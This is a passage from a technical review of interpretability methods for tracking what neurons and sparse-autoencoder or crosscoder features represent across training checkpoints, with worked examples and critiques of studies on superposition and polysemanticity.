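The trackers described so far give each neuron a single label or a single position, which works badly for a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car bonnets. Such neurons are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found evidence of them. A tracker should give a neuron two labels throughout if it has responded to cats and cars since the first epoch, but should show that the neuron learned something new if it started responding to cars late in training.

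### More features than neurons

If every feature had its own neuron, a layer of 512 neurons could represent only 512 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. In the paper's model, each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in the layer's activations. When two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activations are $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. A layer of $n$ neurons can have only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these extra directions, but the features then interfere with each other, which makes absent features look slightly present.

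"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

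An opposite pair stores two features in one number, using positive values for one and negative values for the other. The features cancel if both are present, but two independent features that each occur 20% of the time coincide in only 4% of cases. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare. If it happens in a layer of neurons, the layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to several features. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

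Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, calculated which features would share. They defined a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If five features have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, the denominator is 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 0.4 and together they use up both dimensions.

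The loss is lowest when the most important features have a full dimension each, the least important ones have none, and those in between share what is left. For one simple network, Scherlis and colleagues could solve for the best arrangement exactly. Features shared dimensions if their importance $v$ was in the range

$$\frac{2}{k-1}\lambda < v < \lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a threshold that depends on the number of available dimensions, and $k$ is the kurtosis, which is high when features are usually absent. If every feature is present 5% of the time, with positive and negative values of equal size, $k$ is 20, and features with an importance between about $0.11\lambda$ and $\lambda$ share dimensions. If every feature is present half of the time, $k$ is 2 and no features share dimensions.

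Moderately important concepts that rarely occur are therefore the most likely to share neurons, and a tracker that gives each neuron only one label will probably miss them most often. The calculation covers only the best final arrangement, so it doesn't predict when during training concepts begin to share neurons.

### Collisions at the start of training

A neuron can also become polysemantic when its layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Before training, the weights are random, so each feature correlates slightly more with one neuron than with any other. If training favours sparse activations, it increases this difference until that neuron alone represents the feature. Sometimes one neuron starts with the highest correlation with two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, and ends up representing both.

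With $m$ neurons, the probability that two given features collide in this way is $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ features, so about $n^2/2m$ pairs collide. In a toy network, about half of these collisions should disappear during training, because two features that push a neuron in the same direction interfere with each other. The rest push it in opposite directions, which costs the network nothing, and leave about

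$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 features fit this formula fairly well. It gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, so doubling the width of a layer only halves their number.

Real networks may have fewer such neurons. No two features occurred together in these experiments, whereas a real photograph can contain both a dog and an airplane, which would favor separating the two during training. The neurons could also take negative values, unlike neurons with the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. If collisions cause a neuron's polysemanticity, a tracker should find both concepts early in training.

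### Monosemantic neurons increase with training time in toy models

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, followed the number of monosemantic neurons during training. They generated inputs from 512 artificial features, with about eight present at a time, and compressed each input to 64 numbers. A network, usually with 1,024 neurons, had to recover the original features. They measured how monosemantic neuron $i$ was by

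$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0, h_i(F_j))},$$

where $h_i(F_j)$ is the neuron's activation when only feature $j$ is present. A neuron that responds equally to two features and to nothing else has a score of 0.5. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic only if its score exceeded 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. A concept tracker could therefore give very different results for two training runs with identical loss curves, even if neither network is better at its task.

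In some networks, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising well after the loss had flattened. The effect was clearest when some features were much more common than others, as some words are in natural language. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that these networks were still learning the rarest features, which gained neurons of their own but hardly affected the loss.

Calculating this score for a real network requires a full list of its features. The nearest evidence from image classifiers suggests the opposite. In Zimmermann and colleagues' ResNet-50, neurons became less predictable after the first epoch, and in three of Dreyer and colleagues' four networks, the images that most activated a neuron became less alike. But both measures depend on how similar the images look, so they don't show whether the number of concepts per neuron rose or fell.

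### Whether single neurons are special directions

Feature directions might also be misaligned with individual neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. With two features and two neurons, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees would make a neuron respond equally to both features. Tracking individual neurons makes sense only if training tends to align features with them.

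Elhage and colleagues expect some alignment between concepts and individual neurons because an activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' directions different from all others. The residual stream, the main pathway between a transformer's layers, has no such function, so there is no reason to expect its individual components to have meanings.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether concepts align with individual neurons by randomly rotating AlexNet's conv5, which replaced each of the layer's 256 neurons with a random mixture of all 256. The layer lost 80% of its distinct detectors. If neurons were no more meaningful than other directions, Network Dissection should have found about as many concepts after the rotation as before. It found fewer concepts as the rotation increased.

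The rotation barely affected what a network could learn from the layer. In a related test, Zhou and colleagues started with a network that had 50.3% accuracy and retrained the layers above this one. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. Concepts could therefore rotate away from individual neurons during training, and a tracker would show most of those concepts disappearing while accuracy stayed the same.

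This is strong evidence that the neurons in that layer are better units than random directions. But random directions are a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't show whether carefully chosen directions would match concepts better than neurons do. A neuron can also be a better unit than a random direction and still respond to several concepts. Network Dissection keeps only the concept with the highest IoU, so it counts a neuron that detects both cats and cars as a detector for only one of them.

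The experiment also showed a weakness of judging neurons by their top images. The top images for one of the random mixtures consistently seemed to show heads, but over the whole dataset the mixture matched heads less well than the best single neuron did.

### How a polysemantic neuron misleads a map

Concept-Monitor places a neuron at a weighted average of word positions. Suppose that "cat" is at (1, 0), "car" is at (0, 1), and an unrelated word, "toaster", is at (0.71, 0.71). If a neuron responds only to cats and cars, its position depends on the share of the weight that goes to "car":

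| Share for "car" | Position | Distance to "cat" | Distance to "car" | Distance to "toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.77 |

With equal shares, the neuron is 0.29 from "toaster" and 0.71 from both "cat" and "car". If the share for "car" then falls to 0.3, the neuron moves 0.28 without learning anything new, and "toaster" is still the nearest word. At a temperature of 0.01, which Khan and colleagues chose, a gap of less than 0.01 between the scores for "cat" and "car" is enough to cause that move. A neuron that gradually switched from cats to cars would seem to respond to toasters partway through.

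The problem looks worse in two dimensions than it is in a larger space. If any two words in a larger space have a cosine similarity of 0.7, a neuron halfway between two of them is at a distance of 0.39 from each and 0.67 from every other word, so a reader could still identify its concepts. With five equally weighted concepts, the distances are 0.49 and 0.60, which makes the concepts much harder to identify. Real words are also unevenly spaced, so some other words will lie closer to the midpoint than in this example.

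ConceptEvo's map has the same ambiguity. If half of a neuron's top images show cats and half show cars, the neuron lands between the cat neurons and the car neurons because it shares images with both. That position is a reasonable summary of its responses, but a neuron that detects something truly intermediate could land in the same place.

A tracker could reduce the ambiguity by also reporting how spread out a neuron's concepts are. For Concept-Monitor, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of word $i$, $f(w_i)$ is the word's position and $u$ is the neuron's position, one such measure is

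$$V = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\|f(w_i) - u\|^2.$$

In the example, the spread is 0.5 for the neuron with equal shares, 0.42 after the share for "car" falls to 0.3, and 0 for a neuron that detects only toasters. Two related words, such as "dog" and "puppy", would give a low spread even with equal shares.

Labels based only on the strongest activations can miss a concept, such as dogs for the ResNet-50 neuron that responded most to skiing. Suppose a probing dataset has 1,000 cat photographs, which activate a neuron at 5 on average, and 1,000 car photographs, which activate it at 4. If both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the top ten images will include about 9.6 cats and 0.4 cars on average, so the neuron will appear to detect only cats. If its average response to cars later rises to 5, about half of the top ten will be cars, and the tracker will report cars as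 a new concept even though the neuron already responded to them.

### Several labels for one neuron

One response is to measure how polysemantic each neuron is, as Gupta and Kumar (2025) do in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, embed them with CLIP and sort them into two to five clusters. Their index multiplies three scores for how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the images' class labels, and how clearly a text description fits each one. They calibrate each score against random data so that 0.5 means chance. A neuron at chance on all three would have an index of $0.5^3 = 0.125$.

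In a fully trained ResNet-50, the index was higher in the last group of layers than in the group before it. The top patches of one high-scoring neuron split about 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage. For ten high-scoring neurons, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the patch that activated each one most. A replacement from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. The drop is odd, because patches in the other cluster are also supposed to activate the neuron strongly.

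The index itself has two problems. To obtain random data for the cluster score, Gupta and Kumar rotate all of a neuron's embeddings together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters should be just as well separated afterwards and every neuron should score about 0.5. Yet they report that this score perfectly distinguishes real neurons from random data in the last group of layers, so something else in the calculation must be causing the difference. The text score checks only that each cluster has a clear description, not that the descriptions differ, so two clusters of dog faces could both match "dog" and score well.

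The results are also too unstable for tracking. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per neuron instead of 50, the new ranking of neurons correlated with the old one at only about 0.42. They acknowledge that the index may miss concepts with moderate activations, such as the cars in the example above.

Another approach gives different labels to different levels of activation. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, calculate a neuron's mean activation $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ over texts about a given topic, then assign that topic the range from $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ to $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.2-3B activated near the middle of its technology range for news articles about microchips. The articles that activated it near the top of this range mixed technology with business.

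One test of these ranges was to remove a topic from a model by zeroing the neurons that responded most to it, either completely or only when their activations fell within the topic's range. In GPT-2, tested on 14 categories of encyclopedia articles, both methods cut accuracy on the target category from 99% to about 20%. Zeroing whole neurons lowered accuracy on the other categories by 15.4 percentage points, while zeroing only the range lowered it by 1.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, the corresponding losses were 91.2 and 66.3 points, so most of the unwanted loss remained even when only the range was zeroed.

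Overlap between ranges could explain the damage. If a neuron's activations average 1 for sport and 2 for business, each with a spread of 0.5, the sport range runs from −0.25 to 2.25 and also contains 69% of the business activations. The means would have to differ by at least 2.5 for the two ranges to be separate.

These results also may not apply to the neurons that this report follows. Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one component of the hidden state that passes between layers, not a hidden unit of an MLP block. Elhage and colleagues argue that there is little reason to expect such components to have separate meanings. The ranges would also need regular updating during training, because a neuron's usual activation and spread can drift while its concepts stay the same.

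Other methods give a neuron several descriptions. PRISM (Kopf and colleagues, 2025) groups the inputs that activate a neuron most and has a language model summarise each group, as Haider and colleagues explain. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) separates a neuron's concepts by the neurons in earlier layers that activate it. If cats and cars activate a neuron through different earlier neurons, PURE can treat the neuron as two units. This could be especially useful during training, because a tracker might show when the connections for cars first formed.

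These methods were designed for fully trained networks, and none of the studies appears to have followed a network through training. Before using any of them to track neurons, researchers would need to label the same checkpoint twice with different inputs and see how often the number of concepts per neuron changed. Otherwise they might mistake a second cluster that comes and goes by chance for a concept that the neuron repeatedly learns and forgets.

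### The case that most neurons have one job

In the widely read essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the idea that neurons are hopelessly mixed. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

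Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata reports that after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons responded to broader concepts, such as all cars, rather than to several unrelated ones. Larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

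Earlier evidence suggests that architecture matters. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, changing the activation function raised the share of a language model's MLP neurons with an easily recognisable meaning from 35% to 60%, but the change may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that responds positively to cats and negatively to cars would count as two poles with one job each. It would still need two labels in a tracker, and averaging its positive and negative activations could hide both concepts. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes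 and on what counts as one job.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's concept extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these responses were unrelated. A tracker that recorded all of a neuron's concepts would show how one led to the next, while one that recorded a single label at a time might show two abrupt changes.

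*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, tested a related claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most neurons had a single function or one far more important than the others, although some were genuinely polysemantic. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts for each passage of text raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, compared with random text.

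The description "American states" might score well against random text for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because few random passages mention any state. Focusing on strong activations also suits some networks better than others. In Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50, the tenth of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 31% of its total effect.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire studies, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if the loss could rise by no more than 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Tigges and colleagues' model needed only 7.8% of the neurons in its selected experts, so it may not be typical. This is a fair objection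 to generalising from one model, but it concerns how many neurons are in use, not how many concepts each neuron responds to.

Part of the dispute comes from whether researchers label a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Someone tracking the neuron by its inputs would call it polysemantic, while someone tracking it by its outputs could give it a single label.

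Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributed "cat" in one sentence and "car" in another would never contribute both at once, but a tracker would still have to follow two concepts. The finding therefore doesn't show that 99% of neurons are monosemantic.

The Goodfire studies give good reason not to assume that a typical neuron in a modern language model is an arbitrary mixture, but they don't make the current trackers reliable. Khan and colleagues used a ResNet-18 in which only about a fifth of the neurons in the last group of layers passed the cut-off for interpretability. Even a small share of polysemantic neurons would produce many false changes on a map. The 7% of poles with two related functions should cause less trouble, since related concepts lie close together.

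### Neurons that might compute relations

Some apparently polysemantic neurons might respond to a relation between concepts. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, suggests that a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" might compute something about their combination, such as "fashionable". The combination of "late" and "meeting" might instead indicate a problem. On this view, giving the neuron two separate labels would not describe its function.

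Claflin tested features learned by a sparse autoencoder, not individual neurons. Adding a component that combined these features reduced the error in reconstructing a language model's activations by 41.3%. But weighted sums made up about 94% of this component by average weight. A weighted sum can't represent a meaning that arises only when two concepts occur together, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from capturing such meanings.

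The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The more direct evidence comes from one of 7,500 secondary features, which Claflin chose because it responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion. When Claflin changed the feature's strength, the effects on formal and emotional vocabulary were not additive ($p = 0.027$). The texts that activated the feature most didn't reveal what it meant.

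Researchers could test it on a single neuron by showing the network images with neither concept, with each one alone, and with both. If $a$ is the neuron's average activation, the interaction is

$$a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{cat}} - a_{\text{car}} + a_{\text{neither}}.$$

If a neuron's activation is 4 when both concepts are present, 1 when only one is present and 0 when neither is, the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The neuron therefore responds more to the combination than the sum of its responses to each concept alone. A threshold in the activation function can produce the same result, so researchers would also have to check whether later layers use the combination.

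### Using training histories to identify the cause

Comparing training checkpoints could help show why a neuron responds to several concepts. If the cause was a chance collision, responses to both concepts should appear early and strengthen together. If it was recursive generalization, one should appear first and the other should develop from it through intermediate responses. In superposition, the neuron could start responding to an unrelated concept later, perhaps when the network begins to learn rarer features.

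To tell these histories apart, a tracker would have to record each concept's score separately at every checkpoint, including weak and negative responses. Separate curves for "cat" and "car" would show whether one concept was replacing the other or both were present throughout. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect already score every concept in their lists, so researchers could plot these curves without a new labelling method. They would still need a noise floor, and the curves would cover only the concepts in the list.

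## Following learned features instead of neurons

Plotting a single neuron's scores also misses concepts that a layer spreads over many neurons. Many researchers therefore follow learned features instead. These features are directions that combine neurons, such as three parts neuron 12 to one part neuron 40. A second model, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), finds these directions without a word list. Researchers have used SAEs to make detailed timelines of what language models learn, but SAEs make errors of their own, some of which look just like learning.

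### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a layer's activations for one input, $x$, and rewrites them as a sum of features:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's strength for this input. The SAE also learns $e_i$, $b_i$ and $c$. The number of features, $F$, is usually many times the number of values in $x$. Training minimises

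$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any one input.

Suppose some inputs activate two neurons at 3 each. The SAE could use one feature per neuron, each at strength 3, for a penalty of $6\lambda$. It could also use a single feature that points halfway between the two neurons, at strength $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$, for a penalty of $4.24\lambda$. If such inputs are common, training favours the single feature, so the SAE learns one feature for the two neurons acting together.

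TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input. Most of the studies below apply their SAEs to the residual stream, so the features are combinations of its components, not of MLP neurons.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

The list of features that an SAE learns is often called its dictionary. The order of the features is arbitrary, like the order of neurons in separate training runs. Two SAEs often learn different features too, so reordering one dictionary often won't make it match the other.

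Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by $e_i$ and once by $d_i$. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of features were shared. For one layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, 42% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the others.

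Some unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. So an SAE's dictionary can lack a concept that the network represents and another SAE would have found. Overlap was higher for SAEs with the L1 penalty in the formula above than for TopK SAEs. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries.

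Training a new SAE at every checkpoint would make features seem to appear and disappear even if the network had stopped changing. There are three main ways to follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next, and some handle this problem better than others.

### Matching features by what activates them

The most direct way to follow features is to train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this for four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They ran the same 20,000 tokens through every checkpoint, correlated the features' activations, and found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They accepted a match if its correlation $r$ was at least 0.5.

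That is a lenient cut-off, since at $r = 0.5$ one feature's activations account for only a quarter of the variance in the other's. Errors can also build up along a chain of matches. If A matches B at 0.5 and B matches C at 0.5, A and C may be uncorrelated. This doesn't seem to have happened with the longest-lasting features, because their activations at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with their final ones.

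Stecher and colleagues call a feature persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 such features among the 2,408 active at the end of training in Pythia-160M, and 49 among 4,114 in Pythia-410M. By step 1,000 of 143,000, 73% of the persistent features in Pythia-160M and 59% of those in Pythia-410M were present. They conclude that a lasting core of features forms in the first 1% of training.

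The selection rule accounts for part of this, because a feature that has to be stable in four of six checkpoints can't first appear near the end. Stecher and colleagues also report that stricter rules strengthen the result, since all 37 features that were stable in all six checkpoints existed by step 1,000. But step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints, so any feature stable in all six must exist by then.

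They then removed whole groups of features at once, from all four layers, and measured the rise in loss. They compared the persistent features with two other groups of about the same size. They chose these groups from a hierarchy in which a broad feature sits above a narrower one if it is active on most of the same tokens. One group came from the same level as the persistent features but had been stable for fewer checkpoints. The other came from the lowest level and was meant to show how much the loss rises when unimportant features are removed.

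| Model | Persistent features | Less persistent, same level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 nats (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 nats (0.48 to 0.56) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Removing the persistent features did the most damage in both models, although the first two intervals for Pythia-160M overlap considerably. In Pythia-410M, removing the supposedly unimportant group did more damage than removing the less persistent one (0.24 nats against 0.14). A high place in the hierarchy therefore doesn't make a feature important, and the lowest level isn't the near-zero baseline it appeared to be in the smaller model.

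Pythia-160M barely depended, as a group, on the persistent features with recognisable meanings, which is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to track concepts. Removing the 32 persistent features that a language model could label with reasonable confidence raised the loss by 0.001 nats, while removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91. Many of those 19 respond to fragments of text encoding, such as the symbol that replaces an unreadable character.

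The SAEs were also weak. Each was trained on about 256,000 activations, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens. The SAEs were also TopK, the type that varies most between seeds. Retraining with other seeds changed the number of persistent features by no more than 12%, and the gap between persistent and less persistent features in Pythia-410M reappeared each time. Similar counts don't show that the same features came back, though. The study also excluded any feature active on fewer than one token in 200, which must leave out most features for specific topics.

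False births could also distort the timeline. In Pythia-410M, births (weighted by how many tokens the new features were active on) fell about fivefold between the first 1,000 steps and the next 9,000. Because the second period is nine times as long, the rate per step fell 44-fold. But two separately trained SAEs will learn some different features however few steps separate their checkpoints, and dividing these false births by a longer period makes them appear to slow down too. Training two SAEs on the same checkpoint and counting the births and deaths between them would give a noise floor, like the one Wilam measured for neurons.

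### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Track, which avoids matching features between checkpoints. It trains an SAE on the first checkpoint in the usual way, then uses its weights as the starting point for the next checkpoint's SAE. If the network has changed only a little, each feature should need only a small adjustment and keep its number.

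This method also takes far fewer training tokens. In the paper's example with Pythia-410M, the first SAE took 300 million tokens and each later one took 5 or 15 million. Following about 57 checkpoints therefore took around 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion if every SAE had needed as many as the first.

Xu and colleagues saw three patterns among 256 features. Some kept responding to the same token, such as "century". Others shifted to a new token or a broader concept. A third set began as noise and gradually came to respond to related inputs, such as "authentication" and "getRole()". One feature first responded to "firm" in every sense, including "a firm threat" and "landscape design firm", but by the end of training its top examples were all companies.

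To measure how gradually features form, they took the 25 inputs that activated each feature most at the end of training and looked back at how the network had represented them earlier:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{top inputs of } i \text{ at } t) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{random inputs at } t).$$

Each term is the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations at checkpoint $t$. For features tied to one token, $M_i$ was high from the start, and for broader concepts it mostly rose smoothly. This measure is stronger evidence than the three patterns because it uses only the final SAE to choose the inputs and then measures the network's own activations. But it can't detect features that disappeared before the end of training.

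The directions of many features kept changing after their meanings had settled. Stecher and colleagues found the same with a different test. When they replaced the persistent features' directions in the final model with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the features.

A feature can keep its number without keeping its identity. If it becomes useless to the SAE, training may reuse its slot for something else, which would look like a shift in meaning. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that strict tracking is impractical, especially early on, when features merge and the checkpoints differ a lot. To check whether the direction of tracking mattered, they also started from the final SAE and worked backwards. The overall trends were the same, but that doesn't show that individual features followed the same paths.

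### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids both problems by learning one list of features for all the checkpoints at once. It reads the activations of every checkpoint for the same input, $a^t(x)$, and computes a single strength for each feature. Each feature then has a separate direction $d_i^t$ for each checkpoint $t$:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_t E^t a^t(x) + b\Bigr), \qquad \hat{a}^t(x) = c^t + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^t.$$

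The loss adds up the errors and the penalties over the checkpoints:

$$L = \sum_t \|a^t(x)-\hat{a}^t(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_t\sum_i \Omega\bigl(f_i(x)\,\|d_i^t\|\bigr).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that grows with a feature's contribution. The directions no longer have length 1. Their lengths, called decoder norms, show when a feature exists.

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has strength 2 on some input, but the earliest checkpoint doesn't distinguish plurals. If the feature's direction at that checkpoint had length 0.5, the crosscoder would add a contribution of length 1 that corresponds to nothing in the activations. On average this would add 1 to the squared error, as well as a penalty. Training therefore shrinks the direction towards zero at that checkpoint and lets it grow at later ones, where it helps. A plot of the direction's length over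 time shows the feature appearing.

Ge, Shu and colleagues tested this interpretation on Pythia-160M in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to predict from the network's activations whether each feature was active. The probe's error tended to be lower when the feature's norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87. The norms therefore reflect something in the network, although the probes' labels came from the crosscoder itself.

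Researchers used crosscoders to follow features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B across 32 checkpoints and found two kinds. Some features existed in the randomly initialized network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features turned to directions nearly at right angles to their old ones, and after that they rotated slowly.

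Yet the loss falls fastest before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues explain this by two stages of learning. In the first, the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions came close to these statistics early on, and the loss approached the lowest value possible from them alone. The model formed most of its features only after that, and it needed them to improve further. Ge and colleagues found the same pattern in two more Pythia-160M models with different seeds, in a GPT-2 model, and when they used half as many checkpoints.

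Simple features tended to appear first. Features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The link between complexity and timing was weaker in a random sample of 100 features. Complexity, as rated by a language model, had a correlation of 0.31 with timing and accounted for about a tenth of the variation.

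Most features lasted once they had formed. Ge and colleagues report that they were present in over 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and stayed to the end would be present in only 66%, because 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later. This fits what Wilam saw in OpenCoder, where the information remained readable while the neurons that carried it changed.

### When a feature begins to matter

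A feature can be present long before the model uses it for anything. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured each feature's effect on a task, mainly choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject. They started from the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one, and estimated how much this would rise if they set the feature to zero. That rise is the feature's indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}$. Their measure, RelIE, gives each checkpoint's share of the total:

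$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^t = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^t|}{\sum_s |\mathrm{IE}_i^s|}.$$

If removing a feature has an effect of 0.1 at the first checkpoint, 0.1 at the second and 0.2 at the third, its shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
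| The token "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular tokens mattered early in training, and features for grammatical groups mattered later. New features were still gaining importance after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy on the task had levelled off. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, shared features gradually replaced separate ones for the same grammar in different languages. Languages written in Latin script shared the most features. The features Hindi shared with the other languages were mostly for punctuation.

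RelIE doesn't show how large a feature's effect is, so a feature with a tiny influence throughout can have the same shares as a crucial one. It also leaves out the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps by 0.3 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.3 at the next gets 0.5 for both. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature, and they acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee a causal effect.

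Another reason to be careful with the early shares is that the model also has to learn its unembedding matrix, or readout, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. A feature can affect an answer only through this matrix. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Pythia-1B had a similar gap. Bayazit and colleagues' first Pythia checkpoint, at 1 billion tokens, comes at about step 500. Some features with almost no effect at that checkpoint may have carried the right information before the readout could turn it into correct answers.

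### Changes that come from the second model

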